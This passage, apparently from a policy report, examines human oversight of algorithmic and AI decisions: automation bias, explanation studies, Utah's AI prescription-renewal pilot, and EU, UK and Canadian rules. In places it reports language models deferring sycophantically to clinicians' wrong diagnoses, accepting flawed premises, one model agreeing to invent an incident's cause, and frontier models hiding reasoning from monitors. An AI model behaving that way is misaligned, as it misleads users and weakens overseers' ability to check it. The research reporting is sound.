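One group saw the program's recommendation and the evidence behind it. A second group saw the evidence for and against all three prices, with no recommendation. When the program was wrong, the first group agreed with it 74% of the time and the second 53%. When it was right, the first group disagreed with it 18% of the time and the second 24%. The second group's probability estimates were slightly better, and both groups took about 18 minutes.

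The program was wrong about half of the houses in the test, which favours any design that makes people more sceptical. If the same percentages held with a better program, showing evidence on both sides would reduce accuracy once the program was right more than about 76% of the time, even if everyone who rejected a wrong answer then found the right one. People might behave differently with a better program.

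Misleading evidence also led people to the wrong answer. One house had a high true price, but all the evidence favoured a medium price, and everyone who saw it in a follow-up study chose medium.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found that people who could open evidence for and against made no better estimates than people who saw only a recommendation. In the experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated how likely each of four individuals was to earn more than the median income, based on 20 facts such as age and education. They could earn up to £6 extra for accuracy. Those who could open the evidence took about 52 seconds per estimate, compared with 41 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation. Only 63% of those who could open the evidence did so in every round.

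Le and colleagues displayed the evidence automatically, while Kornowicz made people click for it, as Miller's framework suggests. But another group in the German experiment saw all the evidence automatically and did no better than people without AI, so clicking can't be the whole explanation. People with any form of AI also mentioned fewer facts about the individuals when they described how they decided. They seem to have left some of the thinking to the program even when it made no recommendation.

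### When a language model explains itself

The original hotline score came from a weighted sum, so an agency could list the facts that raised it and be sure the list was accurate. A language model writes its explanation the same way it writes its answer, and it can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer.

Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, gave a model 30 business problems containing vague or contradictory instructions. When experts clarified the instructions, the advice's average score for keeping to the constraints rose from 3.2 to 4.5 on a five-point scale, but its score for how easily a manager could act on it stayed about the same. A manager who judges advice by how practical it sounds would therefore have no sign that the model had guessed at what the instructions meant. A second model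 did the scoring, and its practicality ratings didn't closely match those of human managers, so the finding about practicality is tentative.

Models can also accept a user's mistaken premise and reason from it. The same researchers gave four models three flawed instructions. One defined broad market adoption, for a product meant to relieve global loneliness, as 100 users in the first month. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 planned around this figure, and only Claude 4.5 Sonnet questioned it. Only DeepSeek accepted another instruction, to invent the cause of an incident for a customer's report. The study used one scenario for each type of flaw, which is too few to rank the models, and newer models have since replaced them. The results do suggest that models are more likely to accept a merely foolish premise than a plainly unethical one.

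In medicine, an AI may reason from a colleague's wrong diagnosis. Everett's team had already found that an AI's second opinion shifted towards the doctor's first one. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured this shift in 21 versions of eight models on 61 published cases. Each model received a clinician's list of possible diagnoses that lacked the correct one, along with instructions to do its own analysis. On average, the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis fell by 5.4 percentage points. It fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o and hardly at all for Gemini 3 Pro. The models also repeated about a third of the clinician's suggestions that experts had rated as potentially fatal.

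Doctors would find this hard to notice because the model repeats their own idea in what looks like an independent analysis. An explanation makes it even harder to notice because it adds new arguments for the idea. Lopez and colleagues found two partial remedies. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure restored much of the lost accuracy. Running each case 20 times and keeping only the suggestions that appeared in more than half the runs cut the repetition of potentially fatal ones from 32% to 5%. A simpler precaution, which applies the think-first rule to the model, is to get its answer before telling it what anyone thinks.

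Even a sound explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. Spitzer and colleagues cite evidence that models' explanations can fail to reflect how they made their decisions, which makes the explanations little help in checking a model's reasoning. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are getting better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

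### When a reason can be checked

*AI Watchdog* cites five experiments, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. An explanation such as "The school reported a similar injury on 3 May" meets that condition, because a worker can open the report in seconds. But to check "The overall pattern suggests growing risk", the worker would have to read the whole file and form their own view, and most people who are short of time will either accept the sentence or ignore it.

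A reason that someone can check is useful even if it played no part in the model's answer. If the report of 3 May describes an injury, the team should know about it however the model arrived at its recommendation. The model's real reasons matter more when someone suspects that it relied on something improper, such as a family's race. Reading the explanation won't show whether it did, but an auditor could change the race recorded in a set of files and see whether the recommendations change.

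Checking the system's stated reasons doesn't reveal what it left out. All three injuries it cites may be real, while the same file records that the person who caused them has since moved away. Showing evidence on both sides would help if the system searches for it properly. Otherwise, the worker needs to know the file already or have time to read it to notice the omission.

In decisions about people, the decision-maker often has nothing to check a prediction against. A radiologist can compare a diagnosis with the scan, but a hotline worker can't look at the next two years of a child's life. The worker can confirm every fact behind a 48% chance of removal without learning whether 48% is correct or whether removal is a good stand-in for harm. Researchers need many past cases to answer those questions.

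Transparency therefore can't make bounded use safe by itself, and the two field trials suggest that explaining each score doesn't determine whether a tool helps. The judge in Wisconsin saw the criminal history behind each score, with no detectable benefit. The Colorado teams seem to have made better decisions even though nobody explained their scores to them.

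## Do the limits hold once a system is in use?

A person who checks a system's recommendations catches some errors and introduces others. For example, a reviewer might catch half of the wrong recommendations but mistakenly reverse 2% of the right ones.

| Errors before review | Errors caught | Right answers reversed | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 18 | 68 |
| 30 | 15 | 19 | 34 |

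With 100 errors, review removes 32 on balance. With 30, it adds about four, although the reviewer is just as careful. If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of right ones that the reviewer reverses, review reduces errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Here that requires an error rate above about 3.8%. An agency that buys a better system can therefore make a useful check harmful without changing the check.

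The example assumes that each case has only two possible answers, so reversing a wrong one always corrects it. It also counts all errors equally and ignores the reviewer's time. If letting an error through were five times as bad as reversing a right answer, review would be well worth keeping even with 30 errors, because it would prevent 75 units of harm and cause 19.

The example also assumes, less realistically, that the reviewer catches half the errors however rare they are. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searched cluttered images for a type of object. They missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. If the reviewer in the example caught only 30% of the errors once they became rare, review of the better system would add about ten errors instead of four.

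### Following wrong advice

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) distinguishes two forms of automation bias. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the system raised no alarm. A hotline team makes an error of omission when it dismisses a worrying call because the family's score is low. Errors of omission are harder to notice because nothing on the screen gives the team a reason to question the score.

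Researchers can measure errors of commission by planting wrong advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave six written cases with advice from a language model to 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the six cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors who received only correct advice.

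That gap overstates automation bias, because correct advice probably raised the other group's scores. A group with no AI would have shown how much harm the wrong advice did by itself. The trial still shows how far results can fall when the advice is wrong, even when a trained doctor checks it. The 2026 trial with Spanish family doctors found a difference in the same direction but was too small to rule out chance.

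Working professionals make similar mistakes. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London, where police officers judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were. Earlier research also found that training reduces automation bias somewhat but does not eliminate it, and that the bias persists even when people are explicitly told to verify the system's output.

### Going back to old habits

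Staff can also stop using a tool that remains officially in place. Stevenson and Doleac, for example, documented the fading influence of Virginia's sentencing tool. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) had found something similar in Kentucky. After a 2011 law made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions, judges changed how they set bail, but over time they drifted back towards their earlier practice.

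Some of this may be a disagreement about goals. Young people reoffend more often, so a risk tool scores them high, but many judges see youth as a reason for leniency. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia tended to depart from the tool's recommendations in favour of young defendants. A judge who does this deliberately understands the score but has a different goal. Even so, the bail research suggests that such departures usually don't improve decisions.

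Fading use also limits what a short trial can establish. The Colorado hotline trial lasted 16 months, too short to show whether teams would have come to rely on the score or stopped opening the tool by the third year.

### What governments expect of reviewers

Many governments nonetheless treat a human reviewer as the main safeguard. Green collected 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 23 were proposed or enacted laws, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned the Allegheny hotline tool or risk tools in American criminal justice. The documents took three approaches.

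| Approach | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by software | 20 | An agency can escape the rule by adding a token reviewer |
| Insist on human discretion | 14 | People tend to depart from recommendations in the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | No document defines it, and its usual ingredients are ineffective or very hard to achieve |

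The best-known rule of the first type is Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation, which restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". It doesn't cover most of the controversial systems, because a judge or caseworker already makes the final decision in them. Many laws of this type also let people ask for human review afterwards, but by then the decision may already have caused harm, and many people won't know they can ask.

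The documents that call for "meaningful" input suggest that reviewers should be free to disagree with the system, should understand it, and should weigh everything relevant instead of relying on its output. Freedom to disagree is already common in courts. On understanding, Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, people shown a risk score gave more weight to risk than they otherwise would have, apparently without noticing.

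Green concludes from this that people can't reliably do what these policies require. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described one reason in 1983. An agency automates a task because the machine does it better than people, then asks those same people to check the machine. Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one.

The conclusion is too strong if it means that nobody can oversee any system. Green's own evidence includes a study in which Allegheny's hotline staff overrode many of their tool's errors, and the Colorado trial has since found apparent benefits from a tool that staff were free to ignore. Much of the other evidence comes from laboratory tasks. There is good evidence for the narrower conclusion that reviewers' ability to oversee a system varies too much between settings for a policy to assume it. Green would require agencies to produce evidence of that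 ability before they adopt a system.

Some guidance makes matters worse by treating frequent agreement as a sign of rubber-stamping. An agency could respond by expecting its reviewers to disagree regularly. In the example of 1,000 recommendations with 30 errors, a reviewer who had to reverse 5% of the recommendations would make 50 reversals, and at least 20 would be wrong.

### Utah's prescription pilot

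Utah planned from the start to loosen a limit in stages. In January 2026 the company Doctronic began using an AI system to renew prescriptions there, after the state agreed to waive some of its licensing rules. A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The system checks a national pharmacy database, asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and changes in health, and then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a doctor. It can't start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system covers 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control.

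The review schedule is in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's draft agreement with Doctronic, LLC and the state's division of professional licensing.

| Phase | Patients | What licensed doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the system has issued it |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

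The largest change comes between phase one and phase two, when the system no longer needs approval before it acts. This moves it from level 5 to level 7 on the 1978 scale of automation. A doctor who spots a mistake in phase two can only try to reach a patient who may already be taking the drug. Fierce Healthcare describes a second phase with even less oversight, in which the company would check only 10% of cases.

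Review in phase three mainly measures the system's performance. If the system issues 1,000 renewals a month and ten are unsafe, a 5% sample will contain none of the ten in about 60% of months. The other safeguards would then matter more. The system must still pass complicated cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any time.

Phase one is also small. If it covers 250 patients without a serious error, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2%. Even if each patient renewed two drugs, there would be fewer than three renewals on average for each drug on the list, so the phase could provide little evidence about any single medicine.

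#### The early results

In May, the state published results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second doctor then reviewed these cases. Overall, at least one doctor thought renewal was appropriate in 97% of the cases where the system had recommended it.

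This procedure can only raise the system's score. A second doctor could approve a recommendation that the first had held back, but the published account does not describe a second review of recommendations that the first had approved. If automation bias led a doctor to approve an unsafe renewal, that approval would count as agreement with the system. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, though the state has since started an independent review.

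The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, adds that the doctors agreed with the system as often as with each other. If so, 91% is about as high as any system could score on this test, and the test can't show whether the system is better or worse than a doctor. The state rated the risks in the disputed cases as generally mild.

The system passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor. The doctors considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of these cases. But the state's policy office welcomed the caution in a data sheet quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, and said of reducing it that "we aren't rushing to see that happen".

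Tuning involves a trade-off that the percentages don't show. Out of 1,000 requests, the system would escalate 280, of which about 87 would be overly cautious and 193 appropriate. If a looser setting let through half of the overly cautious escalations and a tenth of the appropriate ones, about 43 patients would get their medicine sooner, but about 19 who needed a doctor's attention wouldn't get it before the renewal. A doctor would still see those 19 cases in phase one, but most would go unseen in phase three. Retuning would also make the system somewhat different from the one the doctors tested.

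#### The call to halt

On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The board argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because a doctor has to consider whether the dose, side effects and other medicines have changed. It warned that patients who keep renewing without this check may stay on the wrong treatment for years.

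The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, that the company had to demonstrate safety before each new phase, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot. It also said that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. The board is advisory, so it couldn't stop the pilot on its own.

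The reply answered the concern about phase one better than the one about later phases. The agreement lists benchmarks for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no minimum score. Without a minimum, the company and the state can reasonably disagree about whether 91% is enough.

The state did tighten some terms. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the drug list and screening patients on blood thinners for signs of bleeding before each renewal. It also proposed that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their health records or see a doctor by video. The slides for the board later reported that one drug had been removed from the list and that requirements for records had improved.

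The memorandum also makes the best case for the pilot, which is that ordinary renewals get little scrutiny. Doctors covering for a colleague often approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent test results, and Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills using only dispensing records. But the office concedes that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot targets.

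#### Where the pilot stood in late 2026

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page said nobody had reported a serious safety incident and the office had no robust evidence of benefits yet. Outside testers had found weaknesses that deliberate misuse could exploit. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills. But the pilot was still in phase one seven months after its launch, and in October *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed it among the state's current pilots.

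So the limit held in this pilot for longer than the company seems to have expected, while the wider program grew. A second company, Legion Health, received permission to renew some psychiatric medicines, under Utah Department of Commerce rules that send patients to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. In October the state approved three more pilots. One lets Nolla Health's AI write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of doctors' review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The others cover refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*). All three could eventually operate without human review, according to Vaidya (2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*).

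Doctronic's agreement prohibited new prescriptions, but nine months after its launch a different agreement allowed them. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, had warned of this kind of scope creep. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she describes how people agree to one use of AI and soon find that they have admitted "a much larger presence" than they intended. Utah approved each use separately and publicly, and it brought in outside evaluators for the new pilots. It had also received about 40 further proposals and asked the medical board to help assess them. But the first pilot hadn't yet shown how the system performs once doctors stop approving each renewal, so the later pilots had little evidence from it on that point.

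### Skill, quotas and blanket approval

A limit can weaken even if nobody changes the rules, if the people who enforce it become less skilled. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. The doctors still did some examinations without it. In these unassisted examinations, the share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% in the three months after.

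The researchers suspect that the doctors had come to depend on the AI. Critics replied that the study didn't randomly assign patients to examinations with or without AI, and that the centres did far more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more tired. The results with AI support the critics, because those examinations found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the earlier rate. Unless the AI made the doctors worse even while they were using it, something else must have changed, such as the mix of patients or the workload. The study is a reason to measure doctors' unaided skill, but it doesn't establish that three months of using AI reduces it.

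Loss of skill would matter most where people serve as the backup. By phase three, Utah's reviewing doctors would see a small sample of routine renewals along with the cases the system couldn't handle. If their judgment of those cases declined, the agreement rate might even rise, because they would defer to the system more often.

Managers can also prevent staff from using discretion they formally have. Ross and Herman (2023) reported in the health news site STAT that a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth used an algorithm to predict how long older patients would need care in a nursing home. Managers set staff a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. Staff were allowed to depart from the prediction, but they could rarely do so and still meet the target.

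Ordinary caseloads can have the same effect without such a target. A reviewer who has seven hours for 35 cases can spend 12 minutes on each. If the agency uses the time the system saves to raise the load to 210 cases, the reviewer has two minutes per case, which may be enough to read a recommendation but not the file behind it.

Users of AI agents can themselves give up case-by-case approval. Coding agents commonly ask permission before they edit a file or run a command, but users can switch on automatic approval. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users of Anthropic's coding agent approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

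Anthropic interprets the figures to mean that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. That could be a sensible use of attention, since a person who clicks "yes" hundreds of times a day is hardly checking anything. But the figures don't show whether the interruptions came in time, and people who keep using an agent for 750 sessions may have trusted it more from the start. Watching also works better for programming than for a hotline, because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of the code, while a caseworker can't undo a visit.

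### Making limits last

The most durable limits don't depend on anyone's attention. Doctronic's system has hard stops against controlled substances, which should work as well on the hundred-thousandth request as on the first. An agency can set a similar limit on a hotline agent by not giving it permission to assign investigators. Like any fixed rule, these limits cover only foreseen dangers, and they last only until someone with the authority to change them does so.

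Where a limit depends on reviewers' attention, an office can test that attention by planting wrong recommendations among real ones, as airports do by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. In a 2007 follow-up to their image searches, Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies for missed rare objects, and most failed. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback did help people stay alert afterwards, but largely by making them readier to report a target, which also produces more false alarms. An office that plants errors should therefore also track how often its reviewers reverse correct recommendations.

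Planted cases provide the numbers the review formula needs. If a reviewer catches 18 of 30 planted errors, the catch rate is about 60%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The office has to intercept any planted error that a reviewer approves, which is easiest with copies of closed files. Utah could test Doctronic's doctors this way. Utah's published results compare the system's answers with the doctors', so they don't show how many unsafe renewals the doctors would catch.

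Reviewers need time and authority, but the evidence that these are enough is weak. Most of the judges in the studies Green surveyed already had full authority to depart from a score. An office can at least check whether reviewers have enough time by giving some of them fewer cases and comparing how many planted errors each group catches.

The evidence on written reasons has a similar gap. Green says researchers still need to evaluate rules that require a justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. To avoid making agreement the easier choice, an office could ask for a short reason in a random sample of all cases, including those where staff agree with the system. A second person could then decide the same cases without seeing the system's answer or the first person's. That would expose wrongly approved recommendations, which Utah's second look could not do.

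Finally, an office can decide in advance which results would justify expanding or withdrawing a system's use. In a prescription pilot, doctors might review every renewal until 300 patients in a row had no unsafe renewal. A system that made unsafe renewals at least 1% of the time would have at most a 5% chance of passing this test. The office might then restore full review if doctors found three or more unsafe renewals in any sample of 100. This would happen in about 8% of samples if 1% of renewals were unsafe, and in about 88% if 5% were. The doctors would need to be independent of the company. They would also need each patient's full record, because without it they can't find a danger that the system never asked about.

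These numbers are only examples, and a state might tolerate more errors with allergy pills than with blood thinners. Setting the numbers beforehand makes it harder for a company to argue that whatever result it got is good enough. The count should also restart after any substantial retuning. Utah's agreement already has one limit of this kind, since it expires after 12 months and the state must then decide whether to continue.

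## Who answers for the decision, and how can it be contested?

Even a careful reviewer will miss some of a system's mistakes, and the reviewer, whose name is on the decision, is often held responsible for them. Whether that is fair depends on what the reviewer could have known and done. Who is held responsible also affects whom the injured person can challenge.

### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator can be blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over the system. In this "moral crumple zone", the operator protects the system by absorbing the blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

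One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. The managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

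In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. A safety driver was at the wheel to take over if needed, but investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she had more control over the outcome than the operators at Three Mile Island did. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged the company. But Uber had made the safety of the test depend on one person's unbroken attention.

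The prospect of blame can also lead reviewers to follow recommendations they doubt, which weakens the check they are there to provide. Suppose a hotline supervisor has to sign a written reason for every override. If she overrides a high score and the child is later hurt, an inquiry will start with that reason, but hardly anyone will question her if she follows the score and the visit turns out to be needless.

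### A human decision as a shield

An agency or a vendor may find this arrangement convenient. Green describes how Austria's public employment service promoted a job-seeker assessment algorithm as objective and precise. When critics pointed to its limits, the service called it only a "second opinion" that staff had to review. The service could then credit the algorithm for good results and blame staff for bad ones.

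In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers, as did the police chief, who said that the investigation had failed, not the facial recognition. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had himself admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, so officers had to reject nearly every match to avoid pursuing the wrong person. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the officers, because they chose to use such a system despite opposition from many residents.

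The officers weren't as helpless as the operators at Three Mile Island, because they could have looked for other evidence before making an arrest. Green accepts that operators should keep some accountability. How much they should keep depends on whether the agency should have been using the tool and whether anyone could reasonably expect its staff to catch the errors.

Courts can rely on the same defence. When Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, it cited the judge's discretion and the finding that the risk score had made no difference. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and if it does, its use needs a better justification than the judge's freedom to ignore it.

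There is still a good argument for putting a person's name on each decision. Without a named person, the agency can blame the vendor, the vendor can blame the data, and the people who collected the data can blame the agency. A named official can explain the decision, reverse it and lose their job over it, which gives them a reason to read the file. An appeal body also needs to know who decided and what information they had.

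The unfairness comes from holding one person responsible for what several people did. An agency could instead record everyone involved and what each is responsible for. The supervisor would answer for how she used the 12 minutes she had, and her manager for giving her 12 minutes instead of an hour. The director would answer for adopting the tool and choosing the threshold, and the vendor for faults it knew about or should have found. In Detroit, such a record would have included the chief.

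### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. A court applies it to an individual decision in several steps.

1. Is there a decision about a person that has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way?
2. Does it rest solely on automated processing? If a person had a real part in it, the article doesn't apply.
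3. Does an exception allow it? There are three: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.
4. Are there safeguards? Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable protections of its own.

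The second step looks easy to avoid, because an organisation can buy a score from another company and have an employee act on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. It argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision.

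If the court had agreed, the applicant could have been left without an explanation from either company. SCHUFA knew how the score arose but had made no decision, while the bank had made the decision but couldn't explain the score. The court saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22 in this way. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if another party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's observation that a score that was too low led to refusal "in almost all cases".

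The judgment doesn't specify how strong the score's influence must be, and a high rate of agreement can't prove that influence. The Wisconsin bail judge agreed with the tool nearly as often without the printout as with it. A better test would be how often the outcome changes when the score does. By that test, the Colorado hotline teams didn't draw strongly on the score, because their visits bore almost no relation to it. A bank that refuses nearly everyone below a cut-off does draw strongly on it. European law doesn't govern either American office, but a European court would need this kind of evidence about a similar one.

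### What an explanation has to contain

People subject to an automated decision can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. In the CJEU case *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. As *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out, CK's credit score was good, which made the refusal hard to understand.

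According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it used, so that the person can tell which of their data went into the result. A complicated formula isn't enough, and the court suggested that a company might instead show how much the outcome would have changed with different data.

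Suppose a company refuses anyone with fewer than 600 points and a customer has 580. A list of forty weights will probably mean nothing to her. But if the company tells her that an unpaid bill from 2023 lowered her score by 30 points, she can see that she would otherwise have had 610. If the bill belongs to someone with a similar name, she has grounds to ask for a correction.

MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company can't simply refuse to answer to protect a trade secret. It has to take its claim to an authority or court, which will weigh the interests on both sides. Such a review would have helped Loomis, who never got one for COMPAS. Even so, the customer learns only how the company used her data. She can't tell from her own case whether unpaid bills predict default, or whether the model is harsher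 on people like her.

Article 22 may soon change, because the European Commission proposed rewording it in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments seem to have shared some of that concern. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) describes a compromise text that kept the prohibition but loosened the contract exception, so that an automated decision could count as necessary even if a person could have made it. The governments agreed their negotiating position on the package in October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, so the existing article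 still applies.

### Oversight as a design requirement

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems rather than decisions. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

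This goes further than Article 22, because it also covers systems that only advise. No organisation has to comply yet. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists employment, education and migration among the high-risk uses with a new timetable. The rules for such uses now start on 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

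Article 14 requires that people be able to override a system but sets no standard for how often they must be right. Even if a developer supplies clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button, reviewers might still miss most errors. Talia Gillis, in ECGI's *Regulating for “humans-in-the-loop”* (2022), criticises rules that require a person to decide but test the algorithm as though it decided alone. Gillis and two colleagues show in a formal model that removing a characteristic such as race from an algorithm can increase disparities if the person using it is biased, which an inspector who tested only the algorithm would miss.

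Political commitments are even vaguer. In November 2026 the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. An inspector couldn't check whether a benefits office complies with that. A testable duty might require reviewers to catch at least 80% of planted errors and reverse no more than 2% of correct recommendations.

### Canada and the United Kingdom

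Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making governs federal departments and also covers systems that only assist an official. Before using one, a department completes an impact assessment that places the system at one of four levels. In the wording that Green surveyed in 2021, decisions at the two highest levels require specific points of human intervention, and "the final decision must be made by a human". At the lower levels, a system may decide alone. Departments must also explain decisions and tell people how to challenge them.

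Requirements therefore rise with the stakes, and a department can't avoid them by adding a token reviewer. But the directive is an internal government policy, so it doesn't bind provinces, which run child protection, or private companies. It also requires a human decision at the top two levels on the assumption that people improve on the system's decisions, which the evidence only sometimes supports.

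The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the British version of Article 22 with more permissive rules. Organisations may now make significant decisions by automated means in most circumstances, provided they tell people about the decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", which makes it harder for organisations to avoid these rules by having a person rubber-stamp the output. Ministers can specify in regulations what counts as meaningful.

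| Rule | What triggers it | What it requires of people | What it offers the person affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with significant effects, including some scores | Intervention on request, under the contract and consent exceptions | A chance to comment and contest, and an explanation |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk system, even if it only advises | The ability to understand, override and stop it | Nothing directly, though other articles provide notice and explanation |
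| Canada's directive | A federal system that makes or assists a decision | A human final decision at the two highest impact levels | An explanation and details of how to challenge the decision |
| UK Act of 2025 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Intervention on request | Information and a chance to comment and contest |

British law now does less to stop automated decisions beforehand and relies more on people to challenge them afterwards. That is a reasonable exchange if challenges work, but for years they did not work in the Netherlands.

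### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

The Dutch tax administration pays parents in advance toward the cost of childcare and checks later whether they were entitled to the money. In the 2010s it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. One of the inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International later reported that the officials received no information about why an application had scored highly.

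Officials made the decisions that did the damage, although Liberties' *Tech & Rights* lists the affair among controversies over automated decision-making. The model was also only one source of suspicion. Investigators targeted whole childcare agencies they suspected of fraud, and officials stopped payments to the agencies' customers.

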